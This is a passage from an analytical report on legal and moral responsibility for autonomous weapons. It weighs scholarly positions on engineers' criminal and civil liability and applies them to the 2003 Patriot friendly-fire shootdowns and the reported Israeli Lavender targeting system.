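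More usefully for this question, he suggests that institutions can design future roles to give people responsibilities they did not have before. The manufacturer could appoint an engineer to check the labels, the threshold and the intended area together, and give that engineer the power to stop delivery. An engineer who then skipped the check would clearly be to blame. But if the company ignored every objection, the engineer would have the job title without the power, and would be a scapegoat.

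### Accepting responsibility in advance

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed in 2022 that people could close a responsibility gap by volunteering to take responsibility. According to Bartek Chomanski's summary in *A Moral Bind?* (2023), an army may use an autonomous weapon only if someone accepts responsibility beforehand for anything it does that nobody could have predicted or intended. Taddeo and Blanchard call this a "moral gambit". The person hopes that nothing like this will happen, but agrees to take the blame if it does.

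Taddeo and Blanchard want the person to accept the blame as a judgement on their own moral character, which takes more than signing a form. They also want institutional safeguards so that blame falls on people fairly. An engineer who took the gambit for the drone could not afterwards dismiss the tarpaulin as bad luck, and would have to regard the farmer's death as something they had done. That might well make them test the drone more thoroughly or refuse to release it.

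But agreeing to take the blame does not make a person blameworthy. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan has to pay if the friend does not, but the guarantor has not defaulted. Similarly, an engineer who accepts responsibility for unpredictable strikes may owe the farmer's family an explanation, an apology or money. If the strike was unpredictable, though, the engineer deserves blame only for having taken the gamble, and that blame would be just as fair if the drone had never hit anybody.

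Safeguards would also have to deal with pressure on engineers, since a young programmer who needs a job may sign for risks that a senior manager understands better and profits from more. The farmer, who bears the danger, has not agreed to any gamble. Taddeo and Blanchard think the gambit is permissible for non-lethal weapons but not for lethal ones, so they would rule it out for the drone.

### Bo's path from a programmer to a war crime

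A person is criminally responsible only if they did something forbidden with a guilty state of mind. In *Are Programmers in or out of Control*, Bo examines whether a programmer could meet this test as the perpetrator of a war crime, rather than as an accomplice. Bo uses "programmer" for convenience and admits that it may be hard to single anyone out because of the number of people involved, including labellers and manufacturers.

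#### The causal gap

The programming happens long before the strike and far from it, and the weapon's own behaviour comes between the two. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines the crime of attacking civilians partly by its result, which is death or serious injury. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, requires only that the accused directed an attack against civilians. Bo thinks the gap exists under both treaties because the programmer did not personally direct anything at anyone, even though the Rome Statute might seem to make a prosecutor's task easier.

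Courts usually begin by asking whether the harm would have happened but for what the accused did. This test includes too many people, since there would have been no strike without the commander, the factory or even the road. It can also miss people, as in the example of the three decisions, where the drone would still have fired if only the labeller or only the programmer had acted differently, so neither counts as a cause under the test.

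#### Foreseeable risks within a programmer's duties

Bo prefers theories of causation that consider foresight. Under one American version, a person causes a harm through recklessness or negligence if the harm falls within the risk that the person knew or should have known about. Bo connects this with the tracing condition, which requires someone to understand what a system may do, and turns it into a requirement that the programmer could foresee the risk.

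Foresight alone would still make programmers responsible for too much, because a well-informed programmer can foresee many failures in other people's work. Bo therefore adds that the risk must fall within the programmer's "functional obligations", meaning the dangers that the programmer's own job was to prevent. A programmer who designs a poor recognition algorithm may be responsible for its mistakes, but a confusing screen is arguably someone else's job. Bo would also usually excuse programmers when communications fail or when the enemy changes tactics in ways that are hard to foresee. If the enemy disguises a target to deceive the weapon, the programmer's responsibility depends largely on whether they could have foreseen the trick and protected the weapon against it.

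This is a sensible way to divide responsibility in a large project, but it makes guilt depend on how a company writes its job descriptions. If nobody's duties include checking how the labels and the threshold combine, nobody is guilty of failing to check. A company could even benefit from dividing the work so finely that no one's duties include checking for the danger.

#### Mislabelled data

Bo thinks labelling mistakes might be attributable to someone, but not to the programmers. Other people often do the labelling, and a programmer who receives mislabelled data may be unable to foresee what the weapon will do. The police pickups would be an example, since the programmer wrote sound software and the wrong labels made the weapon target police cars.

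Bo assumes that programmers do not yet know enough about the reliability of data to have a legal duty to check it, but says that this could change. It may already be changing, since Penquitt and colleagues found thousands of missing labels in well-known image collections, and a programmer who has read such work can foresee that a new collection will have errors too. The contractors who made the mistake are also unlikely to be convicted, because a labeller who honestly mistook a police pickup for a military one intended no crime.

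#### The link to an armed conflict

A war crime must take place in the context of an armed conflict and be associated with it. Programmers often work in peacetime, before anyone knows where an army will use the weapon. Bo answers that some programmers write or update software during a conflict. Bo also suggests that a programmer's control may last from the programming until its effects appear on the battlefield.

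The answer about updates is convincing for a team at an army base that changes the settings each morning. The idea of continuing control is more doubtful, because the original programmers could not change or recall the drone once the army had it. It would be odd to say they still controlled it two years after they had moved on to other work.

#### The guilty mind

An engineer who deliberately programs a weapon to kill civilians has the state of mind that a war crime requires. Most engineers whose weapons kill civilians did not intend this, so their guilt depends on what they knew. An engineer is reckless if he has seen test results showing that most of a drone's attacks on town roads would hit civilians, knows that the army will use it there, and releases it anyway. An engineer who should have run that test but never did is negligent.

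Negligence is not enough for a war crime, so the second engineer is not guilty of one, but the first might be. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for guilt in cases of indiscriminate attacks, and the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, says that war crimes must be "willful", which covers both intent and recklessness. The International Criminal Court may be stricter. Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge, and Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) says the court's Katanga case confirmed that accepting a known risk is not enough. Bo treats the question as open, and warns that if accepting a known risk is not enough, programmers could not be found guilty in most of the expected cases.

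Many countries punish negligent homicide, so an engineer whose driverless car kills a pedestrian may be guilty of a crime even without having noticed the danger. War crimes generally require more than negligence, which can discourage engineers from testing weapons thoroughly. An engineer who finds a problem through extra testing and goes ahead anyway may be reckless, while one who never runs the test is only negligent. National armies could correct this by requiring certain tests and punishing anyone who skips them.

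### Who acts when the weapon strikes

Bo's approach assumes that a programmer might have carried out the attack. Paola Gaeta (2024) disagrees, arguing in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* that the person who uses the weapon always performs the attack, however sophisticated its software. She regards the drone as a tool. If it hits a farmer because of a fault, the user has still launched an attack, and the fault bears on whether the user had a guilty mind.

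Gaeta concludes that programmers are in principle outside the law of war crimes, because they usually work in peacetime and without a link to any particular conflict. She raises one possible exception, but only as an idea to explore. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons. If that duty also bound the individuals who study and develop the weapons, they might be criminally responsible for a serious failure to carry it out. This would be a large step, since the article addresses states, and an engineer may have no authority to decide whether a weapon is lawful.

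In a 2014 article with Tim McCormack, Tim McFarland, who argued that software is a form of human control, took a different view of engineers' role. In a passage quoted by the law blog Rethinking SLIC, they observed that a highly autonomous weapon may partly or fully displace soldiers from their traditional roles. They thought that developers might therefore control a weapon's specific behaviour and effects, not just its general capabilities. They also warned that existing statutes and court decisions could make it very difficult to convict a developer.

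Gaeta's account of the act is closer to how people normally speak. The commander, not the programmer, attacked the road with a drone. But the programmer may still be legally responsible, because a person can be an accomplice to a crime that someone else carries out. McFarland and McCormack are right that engineers may determine much of what happens in an attack, and the same is often true of accomplices. A locksmith who makes a key for a burglar may contribute more to the burglary than the lookout does. But the locksmith has to know about the burglary to be an accomplice, and the drone's engineers knew nothing about the road.

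Gaeta also says that an officer who keeps using a weapon after it has hit unintended targets may be acting with intent, even if each new mistake looks like an accident. The same seems to be true of an engineer who receives reports of destroyed farm trucks and leaves the software unchanged. The conflict is already under way and the engineer knows the danger, so two of the main obstacles to liability are gone.

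### Treating developers as commanders

Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, would avoid the problem of negligence by borrowing from the law on commanders. A commander who did not know about subordinates' crimes, but should have, can still be guilty of failing to prevent or punish them. They suggest that courts treat AI systems as "digital subordinates" and treat developers, buyers and operators, as well as commanders, as the people in charge of them. They argue that thresholds and training data move discretion from commanders to designers. Their main subject is software that recommends targets, but this argument is at least as true of autonomous weapons.

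A commander has to train subordinates, step in to prevent violations and discipline offenders. When Scharf and Bazzy apply these duties to autonomous weapons, training becomes designing, testing and correcting the software. Discipline falls on the people responsible for the system, because punishing a program would serve no purpose.

The comparison fails for the drone's original team. The law holds commanders responsible because they have effective control over their troops, including the practical ability to prevent or punish crimes. A programmer who left the project two years ago could do neither. There was also no subordinate's crime to prevent, because software has no intentions and so cannot commit one, as Scharf and Bazzy accept. Alessandra Spadaro states this objection in the title of a 2023 article, *A Weapon is No Subordinate*. The proposal is much better suited to engineers who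 run a system during a war, since they can switch it off.

Scharf and Bazzy also propose extending the law on accomplices to people who knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful results more likely. This would cover the engineer who saw the bad test results and released the drone for use in towns. It would exclude the careful labeller and probably the careless one, which seems right for such a serious crime.

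### Suing the manufacturer

A civil claim seeks compensation, and in an ordinary product liability case the claimant does not have to prove that anyone intended harm. The farmer's family would normally sue the manufacturer, because it has more money than its engineers. Stamp (2021), in *Assessments of liability for violations of international law involving lethal autonomous weapons*, treats companies' programming and data choices as a reason to hold the companies accountable. Holding the company accountable would also ease the problem of many hands, since the family would not need to decide whether the labeller, the programmer or the manager was responsible.

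Holding individuals responsible is very difficult in practice. In *Mind the Gap* (2015), Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic found significant hurdles to personal accountability under both criminal and civil law. A victim's family would have to find out what went wrong, and Abou-Elias and Mauldin point out in *(AI)mageddon* that the error may lie in the sensor, the code, the algorithm or the orders. The army and the company hold nearly all the evidence, and much of it is secret.

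In the United States, manufacturers also have a special defence. The Supreme Court set it out in Boyle v. United Technologies (1988), a case about a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The court held that state law cannot make a contractor liable for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions hold:

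1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government of dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

For the drone, the defence would be strongest for the threshold. If the army had approved 0.90 in writing, the manufacturer could say that it had built what the government ordered. The defence is harder to apply to the learned rule that classifies pipes as guns. The army may have approved a list of classes and a required accuracy, but nobody specified that rule, and a court would have to decide whether such a specification was precise enough. The warning condition gives companies some reason to disclose known dangers, since hiding one loses them the defence, but a company that never tested covered loads has no known danger to report.

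American courts have also protected contractors from lawsuits over military combat. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Relatives sued the United States and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis air-defence system. In Koohi v. United States (1992), a federal appeals court rejected the claims under a rule that bars lawsuits over American forces' combat activities in wartime. Courts have disagreed about how far that protection extends to contractors, but a lawsuit over a drone strike would have to overcome it.

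A family may have a better argument against the state that used the drone. Gaeta explains that international law attributes an attack by a state's armed forces to that state, whatever the software did and whether or not anyone could have predicted it. If the attack violated the law of armed conflict, the state may have to pay compensation under Additional Protocol I. Crootof goes further and proposes a law of "war torts", under which states would pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons even when no individual had committed a crime. Neither approach requires tracing the strike to a particular engineer. An individual victim may still find it very hard to make a foreign state pay.

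### Whether any engineer has been held liable

No engineer appears to have been prosecuted or held liable for an attack by an autonomous weapon. Bo wrote in 2025 that no one had yet been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or another AI-enabled targeting system, and no case against an engineer seems to have become public since.

Cases about cars suggest that blame tends to fall on the person nearest the machine. After one of Uber's test vehicles killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, investigators found failings by both the safety driver and the company. Prosecutors charged the driver and dropped the criminal investigation of Uber. In California, a court convicted the driver of a Tesla that ran a red light on Autopilot in 2019 and killed two people. The driver of such a car still has a duty to watch the road, so these outcomes are not necessarily unjust. But research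 on aviation that Bo cites found that pilots remained the focus of responsibility even as automated systems took over more of the flying. Commanders and operators may be blamed in the same way, although they may have had less influence than the designers over what the weapon recognised.

### Control without liability, and liability without control

People often rightly escape punishment when something they control goes wrong. A soldier who fires at what reasonably looks like an enemy tank controls the shot but commits no crime if the vehicle turns out to be civilian. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller uses such cases to argue that the gap in accountability for autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than the one that already exists for human soldiers. Bo replies that nobody should accept the existing gap as inevitable.

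Heller's argument is fair to an individual engineer who worked carefully, but it is less reassuring about the weapons. A soldier's mistake usually affects only one vehicle, but Gaeta cites the analyst Paul Scharre's warning that a software flaw in one system is likely to be present in every identical system. If the army has bought 500 drones, all of them may mistake pipes for guns. So it makes sense to spare the engineers a criminal trial over an honest mistake, but not to let the manufacturer ignore it. Someone still has to find the mistake, correct it in every drone and compensate the family.

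Whether it makes sense to hold someone liable for what they didn't control depends on whether they must pay damages or go to prison. An employer pays for damage that a delivery driver causes, even if the employer did nothing wrong, and few people find this unfair. A manufacturer or a state can pay for the farmer's truck on the same basis. Prison is different because it condemns a person for something they did. Imprisoning a programmer for a strike they could neither foresee nor prevent would repeat the injustice that Sparrow feared for the commander.

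Engineers do have full control over some things, such as whether they report test results truthfully, tell the army about a known weakness and keep a record of who changed the threshold. The law can punish them for failing in these duties without requiring proof that the failure caused a particular strike. In the United States, lying to the government about test results is already a crime, even if the drone never fires.

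## The accounts applied to the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and to Lavender

The engineers behind the strike on the pickup are invented, so this report could make them as careful or careless as each argument required. Two real systems, the Patriot and Lavender, are documented well enough to test the arguments on facts that weren't chosen to fit them. The Patriot is an American air-defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Lavender is Israeli software that reportedly rated people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants.

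### How a Patriot battery shot down a British aircraft

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq had just begun its descent towards its base in Kuwait when a US Army Patriot missile hit it, killing the pilot and navigator. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry, the Patriot system had wrongly classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.

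The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A symbol on their display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The Patriot sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically, and got no reply. The object now met every criterion for a hostile missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, as their rules of engagement allowed in self-defence.

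The software identified missiles by hand-written criteria, such as how an object was flying. Whoever set these criteria had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, which made them so broad that a Tornado descending towards its airfield met them. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Because people had written the criteria by hand, investigators could identify what was wrong with them.

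The identification signal failed for two separate reasons. The ground crew had tested the Tornado's transponder before take-off, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any signal during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure, and not every kind of power failure triggered a cockpit warning. The Patriot could also have used a simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, but nobody had loaded the codes.

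The missing codes may have been related to the battery's communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay at a nearby battery, and they lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them. The board described the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that it was poorly connected to other units. The Patriot did not act as an autonomous weapon in the sense used here that night, because the crew chose to fire. But they believed a missile was coming almost entirely because of the software.

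### What engineers fixed and what the unit decided

The Patriot's engineers had set the criteria and the symbol on the display before the crew saw anything. The Tornado's engineers had designed a cockpit that could leave its crew unaware that their transponder was not working. The army had written the rules of engagement and trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Planners had chosen a route home that did not account for where the Patriots were. The Patriot crew could only decide whether to fire at once or wait.

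The board thought the system would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. The crew could therefore have changed the outcome, but they had little reason to wait. They were fully trained, but their training had focused on recognising generic threats and had neglected false alarms.

In the invented case of the labeller and the programmer, neither could have saved the farmer on their own. In the Tornado case, however, a working transponder alone would have prevented the engagement, according to the board, and tighter criteria or a short delay probably would have too. As the defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament, no single cause was to blame. The problem of many hands remains, because each person involved can point to somebody else who could have prevented the deaths.

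The broad criteria made some sense. They gave some protection against anti-radiation missiles that the engineers had never studied, and a battery that fails to recognise such a missile may lose its radar and its crew. But the board's complaint was about information that existed before the fighting started, so someone could have tightened the criteria for this war, much as the imagined team at the drone's base removed "armed pickup" from the list after a truce.

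#### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Tornado shootdown was one of three accidents that the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined together. In another, a Patriot mistook an American F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (named in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*). In the third, Fox News reported, a Patriot mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which bombed the battery's radar in response.

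The Defense Science Board said the data were often too limited to establish exact causes, but it found three shortfalls. The encrypted IFF signal worked very badly. Air-defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". The Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software suited a different kind of war. Its designers had made it largely automatic, as a crew would need it to be under heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, it had to pick out nine ballistic missiles among some 41,000 coalition flights.

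Like the drone on the town road, the Patriot batteries faced few real targets among a great deal of harmless traffic. About 60 batteries were deployed, and the committee estimated that they could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure could kill someone. The same software might have been an excellent choice against a hundred incoming missiles.

The committee judged the Patriot a substantial success against ballistic missiles. The system had engaged all nine, and none caused damage or loss of life to coalition forces. But the committee wanted operators to have more control over what the system did, and noted that this would require new software, displays and training. Engineers would thus have to redesign the Patriot before its crews could exercise that control.

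#### Whether the crew made the mistake

American officials later drew a narrower lesson from the Patriot shootdowns. A 2018 United States working paper for the United Nations expert group, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*, cites studies of the shootdowns as showing that failures can often result from "operator error". It recommends better training and closer adherence to established procedures.

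Better training might have saved the Tornado, but closer adherence to the rules would not have, because the Patriot crew had already complied with their rules of engagement. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation also found that they had complied. The crew had been trained to trust the software, and they did. Calling that operator error blames the last people involved for a mistake that engineers and trainers had made likely.

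The paper is less one-sided elsewhere, calling for realistic testing and for displays that trained operators can readily understand. It gives the Patriot as an example of a defensive weapon for which less human involvement may be more appropriate, because a machine can hit incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a gunner. That is a good argument for automation when a battery is under heavy attack, but not for letting the software decide when one silent object appears in a sky full of friendly aircraft.

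### What Lavender reportedly did

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, is based on the accounts of six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They described software that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It had learned from data on known members and looked for other people with similar patterns of communication, movement and contacts.

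Lavender advises people about whom to attack, and other people and machines carry out the strikes, so it is not an autonomous weapon. Taylor Kate Woodcock, a researcher in international law who co-wrote a 2026 study of Lavender, makes the same point in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026). Somebody still had to choose Lavender's target class, training data and threshold, as the drone's engineers did. Lavender is a useful case because insiders have described those decisions, and because a human check came after them.

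A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the team applied the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants, and civil defence workers. The source thought this made the software more likely to pick out other civilians whose communications resembled theirs.

Officers could also change the threshold. One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said they attacked at a lower threshold on days when they ran out of targets. Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people, but the number kept changing with the definition of an operative. When the definition was broad, it also marked police officers and civil defence staff.

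About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff reportedly checked several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the evidence behind each name. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male, because the military wings have no women. That check could reveal that a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to his son or brother.

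The sample measured Lavender's accuracy at one time and with one setting, and a lower threshold would usually let in more mistakes. The 10% error rate therefore doesn't establish that Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 of the 37,000 people. The rate also depends on what the checkers meant by "affiliated". If they shared the trainers' loose definition, they would have counted a rescue worker as correct, just as the test on the town road counted attacks on police pickups as correct.

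### The denials and what later evidence adds

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. They told the Guardian in a statement that Lavender was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed militants eligible for attack, and denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict who is one. A longer statement by the IDF (2024), updated in October 2026, adds that an analyst must identify every target independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Under these rules, Lavender cannot be the sole basis for a target.

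Much of the denial concerns what the rules require, while the officers described what they did, so both accounts could be partly true. The denial about prediction is harder to accept. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a presentation from February 2023 in which the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool that rates people by their likely association with militants. The organisation believes the tool was Lavender or something based on the same technology. In footage that Abraham obtained, the head of data science says that his team ranks the results and sets the threshold, but that people make the final decisions.

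The presentation also helps explain the method, called positive-unlabelled learning. The software learns from people the military already suspects of being militants and from a much larger group whose status nobody has confirmed, so it has no confirmed civilians to learn from. Human Rights Watch objects that such ratings create presumptions about who is a target, although the law of armed conflict presumes that people are civilians. The organisation could not document when and where the military used the tool, or how far officers combined it with other intelligence.

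Later testimony broadly agrees with the 2024 article. In *‘NAZA’*, Abraham and Szor (2026) announced a documentary based on insiders' accounts of the bombing, and Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026) gives the number of insiders as 24. The film also draws on the earlier reporting and shares a journalist with it, so it is not fully independent confirmation. In a document quoted in Kampmark's *The language of extermination* (2026), the IDF calls the film's portrayal of the targeting process distorted and misleading.

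How officers used Lavender, how often it was wrong and how carefully anyone checked it are still in dispute. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, concluded that outsiders could not fully assess the reports without access to the military's systems, which is still true. The officers' accounts are detailed and draw on first-hand experience, so it makes sense to take them seriously, but any verdict that relies on them is conditional.

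### What the four positions make of each case

If software is human control exercised in advance, as McFarland believes, then people controlled the Patriot but did it badly. People wrote the criteria, the computer applied them correctly, and the crew fired. The American paper takes a similar view when it argues that a weapon's programming and sensors carry out the intentions of the forces using it. The Tornado is a difficult case for that argument because the software did what its programmers had specified, but neither they nor the crew wanted the result.

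McFarland can accept this. He would presumably want tighter criteria and tests against friendly traffic, and could leave the crew's role unchanged if those worked. The officers' account of Lavender describes something like the verification required for learned behaviour in the reply under his post. People measured the error rate, found it to be about 10% and accepted it. On this view, accepting it was a human decision, made in advance, that some of the people they attacked would be the wrong ones. This verdict is useful because nobody can then blame the machine, but it also shows that "control" in this sense guarantees little to the people under attack.

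#### Tracking without tracing, and tracing without tracking

The Patriot and its crew failed to track the fact that the Tornado was friendly. One failure would not show that the system generally tracked such facts poorly, but the Defense Science Board said that the encrypted IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises before the war. A system that depends on an unreliable signal to identify friendly aircraft does a poor job of tracking which aircraft are friendly.

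Those exercises make the tracing condition easier to meet. Somebody in the programme must have been able to understand that a friendly aircraft might fail to answer and that people could fairly blame those responsible for the consequences. But the committee was puzzled that nobody had the resolve to fix the fault. If tracing also requires the power to act, as Calvert and Kozlovski think, it is much less clear that anyone met the condition.

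If the officers' account is right, Lavender meets the tracing condition quite easily, because the source from the training team understood what the loose labels would do and B. knew about the error rate. It does much worse on the tracking condition, because a man's rating could depend on whose phone he was carrying. But the system did respond very well to one set of human reasons, since officers who lowered the threshold when commanders wanted more targets got them. A supporter of the theory has to decide whether a demand for more targets is one of the "relevant" reasons. The same question arises for the manufacturer that lowered the drone's threshold to increase sales.

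The verdict would be different on the IDF's account, in which an analyst independently examined each person. The analyst could respond to facts that Lavender missed, so the database and the analyst together might track well enough.

#### Whose risks the designers counted

Value-sensitive design is more about whose interests the designers considered than about whether anyone had control. Broad criteria for classifying targets as missiles protect a Patriot battery but endanger aircrews, who don't operate the system but fly within its range. A design team that interviewed pilots might have learned what happens when a transponder fails without warning.

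The team would still have had to choose a norm. Suppose the norm allowed at most one friendly aircraft for every ten objects attacked. Attacking two friendly aircraft and nine ballistic missiles would violate it, counting only those eleven engagements. If the norm instead allowed one attack on a friendly aircraft for every 10,000 friendly flights, two in 41,000 would satisfy it. Pilots and battery crews might reasonably prefer different norms, but with this method they would at least have to argue about which to use before the war.

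With Lavender, the conceptual inquiry would begin with the meaning of "Hamas operative". A source involved in the training reportedly noticed the problem and was bothered by it, so moral insight was not lacking, but there seems to have been no procedure by which that objection could change the labels. The inquiry could also end in a decision not to rate a whole population at all, but an army at war is unlikely to welcome that or to consult the people whom the software will rate.

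#### A human decision about each attack

A person made the final decision to fire at the Tornado and, by every account, a person approved the targets that Lavender suggested, so both cases formally meet the demand for control over each attack. Article 36 also required adequate information about the target and about why the weapon had suggested it. The Patriot crew knew that a symbol had appeared and that nothing had answered their signal, and B. knew that a voice was male. By Article 36's standard, neither had meaningful control, although the crew came closer because they could have waited.

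The Tornado shootdown also shows a risk in the exception that Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow for missile defence. The exception has to depend on what the incoming object actually is, but the crew had only the software's classification to identify it.

Lavender also shows that people other than engineers can remove judgement from an attack. Two of the officers told Abraham that the army had decided to accept killing up to 15 or 20 civilians along with each junior militant. If so, the army made a decision about a whole category of attacks without seeing any of them, as an engineer does when setting a threshold. The IDF says that its procedures require a separate assessment for every strike.

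Ben Daniel (2026) raises a different objection in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*. He argues that the law examines attacks one at a time, so when software supplies thousands of targets, a human signature on each attack is little evidence of human control over the killing as a whole. This is an opinion essay by a fierce critic of the war, but the point about scale does not depend on his other views. An officer who spent an hour on each name might catch most of the mistakes about individuals and still have no say over how many names arrived, because the people who set the threshold decided that.

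### What each position would change

All four positions are compatible with the board's entire list of causes for the Tornado shootdown. One person might say that people exercised control through bad criteria, and another that nobody had meaningful control because the crew knew too little. Despite disagreeing about control, they could both agree to tighten the criteria, repair the transponder and reconnect the battery to its headquarters.

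Much of the disagreement about Lavender is over facts. A critic and a defender of the Israeli military could both apply the strictest standard of human control and reach opposite verdicts, because one believes the officers and the other believes the written procedures. Access to the records would settle more of this disagreement than a better definition of control would.

The positions differ on whether making only one of the repairs would be enough. The following table gives the answer that each position probably implies. The Lavender rows assume that the officers' account is accurate.

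| Single change | Control through software | Tracking and tracing | Value-sensitive design | Control over each attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot: tighter criteria, crew still trained to trust them | Yes, if tests show few errors | Only if someone understands the remaining errors and can act on them | Only if aircrews' interests shaped the criteria | No, except perhaps under heavy missile attack |
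| Patriot: same criteria, crew with a full air picture and trained to doubt | Yes, if the crew catch the errors | Probably | No, the criteria still put aircrews at needless risk | Yes, if they have time to use it |
| Lavender: corrected labels and a fixed threshold, 20-second check | Possibly, if the remaining error rate is lawful | No, a rating can still follow a borrowed phone | No, unless the people it rates count in the design | No |
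| Lavender: same labels, full examination by an analyst | Yes, if analysts catch the errors | Probably, if analysts can find the relevant facts | No, the loose definition remains | Yes |

The accounts therefore differ on whether to improve the software or better inform the person using it. A supporter of control through software will choose whichever produces fewer unlawful attacks. Someone who demands control over each attack will not accept improved labels alone, however accurate, while value-sensitive designers will want the labels improved even if the analyst is careful.

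Wood wants the people who deploy a weapon to choose its settings, but officers using Lavender reportedly lowered its threshold when they were under pressure to find more targets. Engineers could have set a minimum that no officer could change, or made the software record every change and the reason for it. A fixed minimum would give the engineers more control in the ordinary sense, but they would also be overruling the commanders, and an army would have to agree to that before buying the system.
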